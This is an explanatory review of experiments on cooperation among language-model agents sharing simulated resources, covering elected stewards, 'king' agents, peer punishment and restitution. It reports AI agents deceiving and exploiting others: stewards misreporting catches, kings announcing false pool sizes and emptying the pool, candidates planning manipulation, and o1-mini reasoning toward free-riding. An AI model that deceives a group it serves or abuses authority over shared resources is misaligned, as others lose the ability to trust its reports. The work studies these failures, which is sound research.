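*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* uses a version of GovSim called AgentElect. Its stewards have only the first three powers. They can propose a quota, but every agent still chooses its own catch.

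Each potential steward has a prompt that assigns it one of four characters. A competitive agent wants to earn as much as possible and wants others to earn less. An individualistic one cares only about its own income, a prosocial one wants everybody to do well, and an altruistic one will sacrifice its own income for others. A typical elected group of eight has four candidates with these characters and four voters with GovSim's ordinary prompt. Each month has five phases.

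1. Every candidate writes an agenda that covers its principles, its quotas and its plans for enforcement.
2. The voters read the agendas in random order and vote for one candidate each. The candidate with the most votes becomes steward, and the program breaks ties at random.
3. All eight agents privately choose their catches. They know the steward's agenda, but nothing stops an agent from taking 50 tons.
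4. The steward sees what everybody caught and how much is left. It reports to the group, truthfully or not, and opens a discussion.
5. Each agent records what it has learned for the next month.

The lake's regrowth is less predictable than in GovSim, where the remaining stock always doubles. Here it is multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a limit of 100 tons. The usual catch of 50 tons is therefore slightly too large. Half of the time the lake refills, but the other half it reaches only 75 tons on average, so the expected stock after one month is 87.5 tons. A fixed quota of 6.25 tons for each of eight agents would tend to run the lake down, so a good steward has to lower the quota after a month of poor regrowth.

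The other agents can also pressure a steward into raising a quota. In one GPT-4o run, an altruistic steward called Julia proposed 4.1 tons each. Jack, an individualistic candidate that had caught 20 tons the month before, asked for 6. The competitive candidate and three of the voters supported Jack's number. Julia raised the quota to 5 tons and then to 5.5, a third more than it first proposed. In another run, a prosocial steward asked Jack to explain a catch of 10 tons. Jack replied that the lake had been full while others held back, and that Jack would keep fishing this way until the group had quotas it could enforce.

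### Elected, appointed and leaderless groups

The experiment covered 640 runs of up to six months each. Groups of eight agents ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and groups of 20 ran GPT-4.1. Of the runs, 240 had elections, 320 had one steward appointed by the experimenters for the whole run, and 80 had no leader. In half the runs of each type, the experimenters used a prompt asking agents to be honest, and in the other half they used one allowing agents to conceal their reasoning or manipulate what they told the group.

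The paper reports that, compared with having no leader, elections raised social welfare (the group's total catch) by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6%. Compared with appointed stewards, elections raised the two measures by 16.7% and 35.5%, respectively. The table gives the averages for each set of runs. For comparison, a group that empties the lake in the first month catches 100 tons.

| Model, agents and prompt | Catch: elected | Catch: appointed | Catch: no leader | Months: elected | Months: appointed | Months: no leader |
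|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8, honest | 179 | 167 | 118 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, 8, may deceive | 168 | 153 | 118 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, honest | 178 | 151 | 153 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, may deceive | 133 | 122 | 127 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Gemini, 8, honest | 213 | 190 | 114 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Gemini, 8, may deceive | 206 | 166 | 129 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, honest | 161 | 131 | 100 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
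| GPT-4.1, 20, may deceive | 134 | 118 | 100 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Groups with an elected leader caught more than leaderless ones in all eight rows of the table, but the published percentages look high. Averaging each column before comparing gives an increase of 43% in catch and 58% in survival time. Averaging the eight percentage changes in survival time gives about 122%, close to the published figure. Two thirds of that comes from the groups of 20, where leaderless agents never got past the first month, so almost any longer survival is a large percentage gain.

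In two rows, elections did not lengthen survival. GPT-4.1 agents that were allowed to deceive lasted about as long without a leader as with an elected one. Leaderless Gemini agents with the honest prompt kept their lake from collapsing for 5.9 of the six months, but they underfished, catching only 114 tons. The groups with elected leaders caught nearly twice as much and lasted almost as long, so their advantage was better use of the lake.

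### How much depends on who gets the post

The averages for appointed stewards combine four very different characters. The next table separates them for GPT-4o with the honest prompt. Each row covers ten runs, except the elected row, which covers 30.

| Leadership | Total catch | Months | Survival rate | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed prosocial steward | 220.6 | 5.8 | 90% | 0.97 |
| Appointed altruistic steward | 181.9 | 5.2 | 80% | 0.90 |
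| Elected steward | 178.6 | 4.5 | 63% | 0.79 |
| Appointed individualistic steward | 165.1 | 3.2 | 40% | 0.76 |
| No leader | 118.1 | 1.9 | 0% | 0.76 |
| Appointed competitive steward | 101.2 | 1.1 | 0% | 0.78 |

The average for appointed stewards is what a group could expect if it picked one of the four characters at random. Elected groups did better than this average, but groups with an appointed prosocial steward lasted longer and shared the fish more equally than elected groups in all eight sets of runs, and caught more in seven. In every set, groups with an appointed competitive steward survived an average of only 1.0 to 1.5 months. The main value of an election is therefore protection against a bad steward. A designer who already knows which agent is prosocial would probably do better to appoint it.

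That protection depends on voters recognising bad candidates, which was easy here. The prompt told candidates to keep their assigned character secret, but the selfish ones revealed it in their agendas. One individualistic candidate said it would push for a quota that favoured itself and manipulate the others into accepting it. In a sample election, three voters chose the altruistic candidate and one chose the prosocial candidate. They rejected the other two for putting personal gain first. Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes overall, while competitive ones often got none. Voters would find it harder to recognise an agent that writes a generous agenda and then overfishes. Gemini's voters already gave individualistic candidates more support in some groups, particularly when the prompt allowed deception.

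Losing an election also doesn't stop a candidate from fishing, so greedy candidates need something that limits their catch, whoever wins. The clearest case is GPT-4o with permission to deceive, in groups with one prosocial, two individualistic and one competitive candidate. At their average catches, the four candidates together took about 58 tons a month, more than the lake can replace in an average month even if the voters catch nothing. These groups lasted 1.8 months, slightly less than groups with no leader.

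The losing candidates may also explain why elected groups shared the fish less equally, because altruistic candidates often took very little and competitive ones a lot. In elected groups of 20 with the honest prompt and one candidate of each character, the altruistic candidate averaged 0.3 tons a month and the competitive one 6.6. Appointed groups had only one agent with an assigned character, so most of their members started with the same instructions.

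This difference in membership affects every comparison between elected and appointed stewards. A fairer experiment would put the same four candidates in both kinds of group, with voters choosing the steward in one and the experimenter choosing in the other.

### What else changed along with the leader

The comparison with leaderless groups has the same problem. Half the members of an elected group of eight had assigned characters, while no members of the leaderless groups did. An altruistic candidate leaves fish in the lake whether or not it wins, so some of the gain may not come from leadership.

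Small changes in how a prompt describes social relations can affect the lake. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added a few sentences to GovSim prompts about how agents regard, trust or listen to one another, without adding a leader or changing the rules. They tested groups of three agents across four models and three types of relation. Fully positive relations clearly did better than fully negative ones on a combined sustainability score in 10 of the 12 comparisons. But positive relations did not reliably beat a prompt that left relations out, and stating that all relations were neutral also changed the results. Agents given no such text are therefore a poor comparison group for agents given a paragraph about their character.

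The candidates' own restraint probably doesn't explain everything. In the GPT-4o groups with the honest prompt and one candidate of each character, the four candidates took about 28 tons a month, more than half of the sustainable 50. Subtracting this from the group's average catch leaves roughly 4.5 tons for each voter, compared with nearly 8 for the same kind of agent in leaderless groups. Something about the elected groups seems to have made ordinary agents fish less, though this is a rough calculation from averages.

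The steward's authority could explain the result, but only the steward saw the true catches, so AgentElect tests stewardship and monitoring together. The common prompt makes their effects harder to separate, because it said to all the agents that everybody's catch would be revealed each month. The agendas may also have helped by often including a number, such as 40 tons in total or 5 tons each, since numbers alone helped a great deal in GovSim.

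An experimenter could separate these effects with a few extra conditions, using the same mix of characters in each:

- no steward, but the program announces every catch
- no steward, but the program announces every catch and a suitable quota
- a steward with the same information, chosen at random
- a steward with the same information, chosen by election

Comparing the second and third conditions would show what a leader adds beyond the information alone, and comparing the last two would show what voting adds. A steward with no assigned character would also be worth testing, since AgentElect never tried one.

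### A steward who can take whatever is left

SovSim (the Sovereignty over the Commons Simulation) uses agents without assigned characters and gives one of them a different kind of power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) based it on a laboratory experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. What they leave doubles each round, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. The agents can't talk to or punish one another, and they know how many rounds remain.

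Borah compared four arrangements. In the first, four equal agents choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30. In the second, a "boss" moves last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit. In the third, a "king" also moves last and may take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and may lie about it. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, out of five runs per cell.

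| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the study's eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who announced the pool. Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run as a boss but in none as a king, while the older GPT-4o succeeded in both roles. Gemini 3.1 Flash also preserved it in every run with an ordinary king.

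The words "king" and "peasant" could have suggested a story about a tyrant, so Borah repeated the king condition on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with neutral names instead. The results barely changed. GPT-4o still preserved the pool every time, and GPT-4o-mini still emptied it almost at once.

Most of these kings had no good financial reason to empty the pool. An agent in SovSim earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains after everyone has chosen. Suppose the three peasants take $15 each from a full pool, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns $20 and the pool refills. If it takes all $75, it earns $25 but the game ends. Emptying the pool in the first round therefore earns the king an extra $5 but forfeits up to $220 over the next 11 rounds. It is profitable only in the last round, when GPT-4o's kings took about $75 after taking about $15 in each earlier round. GPT-4o-mini's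 kings took an average of $73 in the first round.

They did this even though the model seemed to understand the problem. In separate questions, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, and all six models in the table preferred the better long-term plan at least 92% of the time. So a designer can't assume that a steward will behave well just because abuse is unprofitable or the model can explain why restraint is better.

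Capping the steward's own catch helps the pool last longer without changing the steward's motives. Across the six models, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king. In 30 matched pairs of runs, it lasted longer with the boss 22 times and equally long seven times. But a cap doesn't guarantee fair shares. GPT-5's bosses took close to the full $30 every round, while the workers took about $9 each. The pool survived because the workers held back, which kept the total at $57, just below the sustainable $60.

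### When a selfish leader may do better

These findings seem to conflict with a result from Port of Mars, a game about a settlement that depends on shared infrastructure. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) ran the game with five players, all controlled by Gemini 1.5 Flash. The infrastructure wears down, and each round the players divide their time between maintaining it and gathering resources to score points for themselves. Claiming some points also damages the infrastructure. Players with selfish characters spent about a fifth as much time on maintenance as cooperative ones.

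*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* summarises the finding that less altruistic leaders were generally better at keeping the settlement alive in the game. The suggested explanation is that selfish leaders are better at pressing other players to pay for maintenance.

The results are compatible if a leader affects the group both through what it gets others to do and through what it does itself. Suppose five players normally contribute equal amounts to maintenance. A leader that contributes nothing removes a fifth of the total, but it can make up for this by persuading each of the other four to contribute 25% more. A competitive steward on the AgentElect lake is much harder to compensate for. Its average catch ranged from 23 to 65 tons a month across the sets of runs. If it takes 50 tons in an average month, the other agents can't take anything without reducing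 the stock. A king in SovSim has almost no way to lead, because it can tell the others only the size of the pool.

Altruistic stewards can also set quotas too low. In groups of eight GPT-4.1 agents that were allowed to deceive, the lake survived for six months in every run under an appointed altruistic steward. But the agents caught only 103 tons in total, about as much as they would have caught by emptying the lake in the first month. Prosocial stewards, who also care about their own income, allowed a catch of 166 tons, although the lake survived in only seven runs out of ten.

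This explanation needs a direct test, since the games also differ in their models, prompts and payoffs. One option is to repeat the AgentElect runs with competitive stewards but cap the steward's catch at an equal share of the sustainable total. If the groups then do well, the steward's excess catch was the problem, but if they still collapse, its leadership was harmful too.

### Stewards that misreport

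A steward that controls the group's information can also lie to it. In the fourth SovSim arrangement, kings announced a false pool size in 108 of 115 rounds. Five of the six models tended to understate it, which encourages the peasants to take less and leaves more for the king. GPT-4o-mini overstated it. The pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average, compared with 4.5 under an ordinary king, a difference that chance could explain. But the king took a larger share of what the others left, and final payoffs were less equal.

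In one AgentElect example, a competitive steward was allowed to deceive. The eight agents' listed catches, including 50 tons for the steward, added up to 144 tons from a lake that held 100. The steward reported these catches correctly but subtracted them from double the original stock and announced that 56 tons were left. AgentElect treats this as false reassurance. It may have been an arithmetic error, but the group would have been equally misled.

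The simplest protection is to have the software that already records the catches send the same figures directly to every agent, including the steward's own catch and the remaining stock. The steward can still propose a quota and question agents that exceed it, but the others can check its claims.

Publishing the figures would also give voters a better basis than an agenda for judging a steward. Frequent elections won't help, though, if a steward can empty the resource before voters get their first chance to replace that steward. Competitive stewards usually emptied the resource within a month, so the limit on a steward's catch has to apply from the first day.

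## Letting agents punish one another

A steward with the power to punish can misuse it. Peer punishment gives that power to every agent, so the group no longer depends on one agent's character. But punishing another agent reduces the punisher's own payoff, so some agents have to be willing to accept that loss.

### Who pays

In the lake example, an agent that takes 20 tons instead of 10 comes out 6 tons ahead, and each of the other four loses 4 tons. Suppose it will do this again unless it loses at least 6 tons' worth of payoff, and that each ton a punisher gives up reduces the offender's payoff by 3, a ratio many experiments use. One agent can then prevent the next offence by giving up 2 tons.

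An agent that gives up 2 tons to punish the offender saves 4 tons, so it ends up 2 ahead. If a neighbour punishes the offender instead, the agent saves the same 4 tons and gives up nothing. Each agent therefore wants the offender punished but prefers that another agent do it, which is known as the second-order free-riding problem. If all four wait for someone else to act, the offender goes unpunished.

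A worse ratio makes the problem harder to solve. If each ton a punisher gives up takes only 1 ton from the offender, punishment requires 6 tons, more than any single agent saves. Together the four agents save 16 tons, so they could still gain by splitting the 6 tons, but each does best if the other three cover its share.

Punishment also wastes payoff. The punisher loses 2 tons and the offender loses 6, but nobody receives those tons and no fish return to the lake. This loss of 8 tons is worthwhile only because the group would lose 10 tons from another offence. If the offender doesn't change its behaviour, the group bears both losses. In the last month, punishment can't prevent any further offences, so an agent that cares only about its payoff has no reason to punish.

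### Experiments with people and with learning agents

People often pay to punish one another, even when it costs them more than they get back. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner studied groups sharing a resource in a laboratory. Groups earned more when they could talk, even though nothing enforced their promises. When participants could fine one another but not talk, the fines and the fees for imposing them used up what they gained by taking less of the resource. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines came close to the best possible result.

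Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported in 2000 that contributions in a public goods game declined over the rounds when people couldn't punish each other and rose when they could. In a 2002 follow-up, they changed the groups every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Participants still paid to punish free riders, although only strangers could benefit if the free riders then contributed more.

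The first AI agents to enforce anything on a simulated commons learned by reinforcement, trying actions and repeating those that brought reward. In *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Common-Pool Resource Appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Leibo and colleagues gave agents that harvested regrowing apples a beam that briefly removed a rival. The agents came to use the beam so often that fewer of them were harvesting at any moment, and the apples lasted longer. This was closer to guarding territory than to enforcing a rule. In *Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior in Artificial Agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that agents learned to enforce and obey a useful food taboo sooner if they also had a pointless one to practise on. These agents need a great deal of practice, whereas a language model has to decide whether to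 punish from its prompt and its earlier training.

### A choice between two groups

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would pay to enforce cooperation. They adapted an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues (2006), in which people increasingly moved to a group with sanctions even when they had first preferred one without. In the new version, seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game, and each round has three steps.

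1. Every agent joins either a group with sanctions or a group without them.
2. Every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in its group's pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among that group's members.
3. Members of the group with sanctions see one another's contributions and can spend up to 20 further tokens. A reward token adds 1 to another member's payoff, and a punishment token removes 3.

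Agents in the group without sanctions appear to receive the 20 extra tokens too, and simply keep them. An agent's payoff for the round is

payoff = (20 − c) + 1.6C/n + (20 − s) + r − 3p

where c is its own contribution, C the total contributed in its group, n the number of members, s what it spends on sanctions, and r and p the reward and punishment tokens it receives.

If all seven agents join the group with sanctions and contribute everything, each earns 52 tokens. An agent that contributes nothing while the others contribute everything earns 67.4. But if each of the other six spends one token to punish it, its payoff falls to 49.4, less than it would have earned by contributing. Each agent therefore needs to spend little on enforcement, as long as most of the group takes part.

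Agents in the game have few other ways to influence one another. They can't talk, and the program shuffles their labels every round, so they can't recognise a repeat offender or gain a reputation for punishing.

| Agents | Share of tokens contributed | Rounds in the group with sanctions | Punishment tokens per reward token | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
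| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 55% | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 46% | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 46% | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 27% | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The first four rows show conventional models and the rest show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each row averages five runs, except those for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which had one run each.

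The people in the original experiment contributed 92% of their tokens, about as much as Llama, but they used 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token. Every model used rewards more than punishment. A reward only moves tokens from one agent to another, so the group's total stays the same, but each punishment token destroys four of the group's tokens. Punishment left agents running the high-effort version of o3-mini with only 37.0 tokens each per round. At their level of contributions they should have earned about 47.5, and they would have had 40 if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o hardly punished and earned the most, 48.1.

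The sanctions may not have caused the high contributions, because the group with sanctions was always available and the agents chose to join it. Llama still contributed 94% in a single run with weaker punishment and 92% in a single run with more expensive punishment. It would probably have contributed about as much without any threat of punishment.

### How the models justified free-riding

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked the agents to explain each decision and had GPT-4o sort the explanations, which could fall into several categories. The table compares o1-mini, whose contributions fell to zero, with the models whose cooperation grew over the game, mainly the four conventional ones.

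| Reason for the size of a contribution | Conventional models | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| Game theory, such as the equilibrium strategy | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| Benefiting from others without giving | 0.1% | 28.3% |

In one example, o1-mini noted that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation and that the other members had been giving about 10 tokens. It concluded that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct for a single round. o1-mini also tended to choose this group because it was simpler or less risky.

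Llama's reasoning also cited its own payoff, on the grounds that a larger pot would benefit everyone, including itself. This is wrong in a group of seven, where an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back only 4.6. The reasoning also mentioned that contributing might earn Llama rewards, which could make up the difference. Llama cooperated more than the other models, but its reasoning about the game was not necessarily the most accurate.

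The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* suggests a more general pattern than the results support. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly stuck to a fixed contribution, such as 10 tokens. Its average contribution rose with effort, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run in which contributions fluctuated. All the reasoning models came from one company, so that company's training methods may matter as much as reasoning.

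The prompt may also have affected the results, since it gave the agents no goal and o1-mini supplied one. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a similar four-player game but tells every agent that its sole objective is its personal score. Huynh and colleagues found that such a goal sharply reduced some models' contributions where contributing helped nobody, so conventional models might also free-ride more if given one.

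### Newer tests of peer punishment

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their experiment between January and March 2025. A test from August 2026, Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gave less favourable results for punishment itself. Four agents played a ten-round public goods game, with and without the option to punish at a ratio of one to three. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had at most 32 billion parameters.

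The option to punish lowered final-round contributions by up to 53% of the endowment in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. With a typical model, agents bought punishment in nearly every run, and contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent the most on it. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never bought any, and their contributions didn't change.

Part of the explanation may be that punishment had little room to raise contributions. Human contributions usually decline without punishment, but eight of the eleven models with complete results were contributing at least 78% of their endowment by the last round, and two of those were contributing all of it. Punishment could do much more harm than good in such groups. Experiments testing whether it helps should start with a group that free-rides without it.

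This test doesn't settle the question about reasoning models either. The only model trained specially for reasoning didn't complete enough public goods runs, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models. Teo's punishment stage, which also didn't raise contributions, used the even older Qwen 2.5.

Agents might not choose peer punishment if they can design something else. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and proposed rules in 30 runs across three environments, but never proposed paying to punish one another. Every penalty they proposed relied on the simulation program or an overseer to impose it. This may be sensible, since a penalty that the program imposes doesn't need a volunteer to pay for it.

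Peer punishment also works only on agents that the punisher can sanction. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) describes a game in which ten agents in two groups draw on one pool of 100 units, but can sanction only members of their own group. An agent gains 1 from each unit it takes and loses 0.3 because the pool shrinks, while the other nine agents lose 2.7 in total. If only one group disciplines its members, the other benefits from the larger pool without giving up anything. Designers could easily face this problem when their agents share a resource with another company's agents.

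### A fishery with punishment, imitation and voting

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, which appeared at the 2026 conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems (AAMAS), studies punishment among agents that share a renewable resource. Ten agents fish from the same lake. Each round, they fish, may punish another agent, learn how others are doing, and then vote on a shared norm.

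Three equations describe the lake and the payoffs:

hᵢ = α eᵢ R

R(t+1) = R⁺ + r R⁺ (1 − R⁺/K)

Pᵢ(t+1) = Pᵢ(t) + hᵢ − c − γBᵢ − βVᵢ

Agent i's catch hᵢ depends on its effort eᵢ (from 0 to 1), the stock R and the fishing efficiency α. R⁺ is the stock left after fishing, K the carrying capacity and r the growth rate. Each agent eats c fish a round from its accumulated payoff Pᵢ. It loses γ if it punishes another agent (Bᵢ = 1) and β if another agent punishes it (Vᵢ = 1). An agent whose payoff falls below zero starves.

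*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* first tests this design with simple rule-based agents. Each one picks a random peer, inspects it with some probability, and may punish it if its catch exceeds the group's norm. The norm is the median of the limits that the agents propose. Agents also tend to copy peers with higher payoffs:

Pr(i copies k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−δ(P̄ₖ − P̄ᵢ)))

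Here P̄ is an agent's recent average payoff, and δ sets how strongly the difference in payoffs affects the chance of copying. When the payoffs are equal, that chance is one half.

Because agents choose whom to inspect at random, a lone offender escapes inspection in about 35% of rounds, even if all ten agents always inspect and always punish. By the fine formula, a penalty of 10 fish would then deter an extra gain of up to about 6.5 fish.

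When the experimenters switched punishment off after 15 rounds, the rule-based groups overfished and ran down the stock faster. In another test, they varied the penalty β and the growth rate r, running each combination 100 times. Heavier penalties generally lengthened survival when r was between 0.25 and 0.75. The design of both tests favoured punishment, because the parameter table sets γ, what an agent loses by punishing another, at 0, which removes the incentive to free-ride on others' punishing. For the switch-off test, the experimenters also chose settings close to the boundary between survival and collapse so that institutions would make a visible difference.

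The language-model version replaces these rules with prompts. An agent sees what some of its peers did and earned, then chooses one villager to punish, or nobody. The norm is now a sentence the group has voted for rather than a number, so each agent judges for itself whether someone has broken it. The experimenters gave each agent an altruistic or selfish starting attitude and ran every condition ten times, for up to 50 rounds.

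The researchers then removed the vote, the learning from others, or both. The results below are averages over three models, both environments and all mixtures of attitudes.

| Version | Average survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Vote and social learning | about 23 |
| Social learning only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

The figure for the full version is calculated from the published averages, assuming all four versions had the same number of runs. The vote seems to have helped, but social learning may have hurt when the agents also had a vote. A likely reason is that an agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock runs down, and others imitate it in the meantime. Vote-only groups that started selfish did particularly well, lasting 38.2 rounds.

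All four versions allowed punishment, so the language-model runs can't show whether it helped. It could even reduce survival, because a run counts as over when the first agent starves, and a penalty of 10 fish can push an agent with few fish below zero while the lake is still healthy.

Survival varied more between models than between starting attitudes. Where fish grew back quickly (r = 0.6), DeepSeek-R1 outlasted every other model and often reached round 50, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds. In a sample of the groups' norms, DeepSeek-R1's group had cut its recommended effort from 1.0 to 0.6 by round 10, but GPT-4o's group took until round 30. Where fish grew back slowly (r = 0.2), the larger models lasted longer when they started with altruistic attitudes, and the smaller ones collapsed early whatever their starting attitude.

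DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so its success is further evidence against a general rule that reasoning undermines cooperation. The two games also have different incentives. An agent that works out its own interest will free-ride in a single round of a public goods game, but the same reasoning can lead it to show restraint in the lake game.

### Voluntary sanctions in a marketplace

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested peer punishment among traders. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could cheat by accepting goods and not delivering its own. Ng and Shen prompted every agent to maximise its own utility and told it that it had no obligation to cooperate.

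In the condition with voluntary sanctions, an agent could give up 1 unit of utility to take 3 from any other agent. The program announced every sanction publicly but didn't reveal which agent had imposed it. Honest agents earned an average of 685 units each over 200 rounds, the worst result of the eight conditions, compared with 1,209 in a market with communication alone.

Ng and Shen conclude that agents left the cost of punishing to others. This can explain why sanctions failed to help, but not why the market did so much worse with them, because a sanction that nobody uses should have little effect. Even in the first 50 rounds, when the market had only its original traders and no cheats had arrived, traders earned 189 units each with sanctions and 318 without.

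The agents may have punished one another and wasted utility by doing so. Since each unit spent destroys four, spending about 0.65 units per agent per round would explain the whole early gap. The threat of anonymous punishment may also have discouraged trade, or the result may be partly luck, as each condition had only one run. A count of sanctions and their targets would help to separate these explanations. The market also has no shared stock, so the result suggests that peer punishment can be harmful but doesn't estimate its effect on a shared resource such as a lake.

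### What graduated sanctions add

Most of these experiments use the same punishment mechanism throughout. Graduated sanctions instead start small and grow with repeated violations, so an agent isn't punished heavily for an honest mistake. Under peer punishment, they also limit what an agent loses when a peer punishes it by mistake or accuses it falsely.

Suppose overfishing gains an agent 6 tons each time and the group always detects it. A flat fine of 8 tons leaves the offender 2 tons worse off after each offence. Fines of 2, 8 and 14 tons add up to the same total as three flat fines. An agent that offends only once is then fined 2 tons instead of 8, but it keeps 4 tons of profit. The lighter start is worthwhile only if the small fine persuades enough agents not to offend again.

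Peer punishment can be graduated, with heavier penalties for repeat offences, only if agents keep the same identity and share a record of earlier breaches. The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* can vary the number of punishment tokens, but they can't identify repeat offenders and punish them more heavily because labels change every round. In the AAMAS fishery, the penalty is a fixed amount.

In *Deliberative Curation*, escalating sanctions also alert the person or company running an AI agent that something needs fixing. Even if the agent forgets a warning, its operator can correct the prompt before the agent loses its access.

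No published experiment with AI agents appears to have isolated the effect of graduated penalties. In the closest condition in the marketplace study, a program moves offenders from a warning through rising fines to suspension, but these steps are combined with automatic detection, and there is no flat-fine version for comparison. *Institutional AI* likewise tested its detection and penalties together.

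The flat fine and the rising series above would make a suitable test, because a three-time offender pays the same total under both. An experimenter could run both on the same lake with the same monitoring and compare how often agents offend again after the first fine. Some agents should get inaccurate information about the fish stock, so that they overfish by mistake, and others should overfish deliberately. Repeating the runs with the agents' memory erased each month would show whether the small first fine teaches agents not to overfish or only delays the larger fines.

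## Returning the catch to the shared stock

Restitution returns an offender's catch to the lake, which punishment alone does not do. It replaces the missing fish even if the offender learns nothing from it.

### From harvest to regrowth

On a lake like GovSim's, a month with voted restitution has five steps.

1. Every agent privately chooses a catch, and the program removes all the catches from the lake.
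2. The program announces who took what, and any agent may accuse another.
3. The agents vote on each accusation.
4. If a majority agrees, the program immediately moves the accused agent's catch back into the lake.
5. The program checks whether the lake has collapsed, and then the stock doubles.

Suppose four agents take 10 tons each from a full lake of 100 tons and an outsider takes 30. That leaves 30 tons, which would regrow to 60. If the vote returns the outsider's catch, 60 tons are left and the lake refills to 100. The outsider can try again every month without harming the lake, as long as every vote succeeds.

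A vote to return a catch only works if the catch still exists when the vote ends, so a designer might hold catches in escrow. The vote also has to come before regrowth, because a late return leaves the lake short even if every ton comes back. In GovSim, the vote could fit into the agents' discussion, which comes after catches are announced and before the stock doubles. In the fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, a vote would always come too late, as the reports do.

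Finally, a majority has to recognise the offence and vote honestly. Suppose the outsider votes against every sanction, and each of the four honest agents independently votes correctly 90% of the time. At least three of them must support the return, which happens in 95% of votes, so the chance of winning eleven votes in a row is only 55%. Copies of one model probably tend to err on the same votes. If all four honest agents always voted alike, the chance would fall to 31%.

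Language models may also be reluctant to vote for a sanction. They preferred rewards to punishment in the public goods game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who doubt whether the models understand deterrence. Models may find it easier to vote for restitution, because the voter gives up nothing and the reason for it, that there will be more fish next month, doesn't depend on deterrence.

### The experiment with a greedy outsider

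*Restitution Over Deterrence*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, appears to be the only published test of this procedure on AI agents. In its fishery, one greedy outsider brought the stock to zero within two or three rounds despite social pressure from the other agents. When a majority vote immediately returned the sanctioned agent's catch to the stock, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight seeds and a p-value below 0.015. Ejecting the outsider or delaying the return was less effective.

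The paper's abstract gives these results without the outcome measure, the group size, the details of ejection or the vote counts, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret. If the measure is survival time, multiplying it by 2.7 would move a collapse from round two to round five or six, while multiplying it by 4.3 would move a collapse from round three past the end of a GovSim run. The published range could therefore describe anything from a delayed collapse to no collapse at all. Results for the same groups with no outsider would help show how much of the damage restitution repaired.

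The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger. If the experimenters paired runs by seed, counting the improved pairs would give a p-value this low only if all eight had improved. They may have used a different test, but eight seeds are enough to detect a large, consistent difference.

Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. The paper takes this contrast as a sign that formal enforcement works because it doesn't depend on social responsiveness.

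### Why ejection did worse

That explanation seems right, but it can't be complete. Ejection and delayed return don't depend on the offender's responsiveness either, yet both did worse than immediate return.

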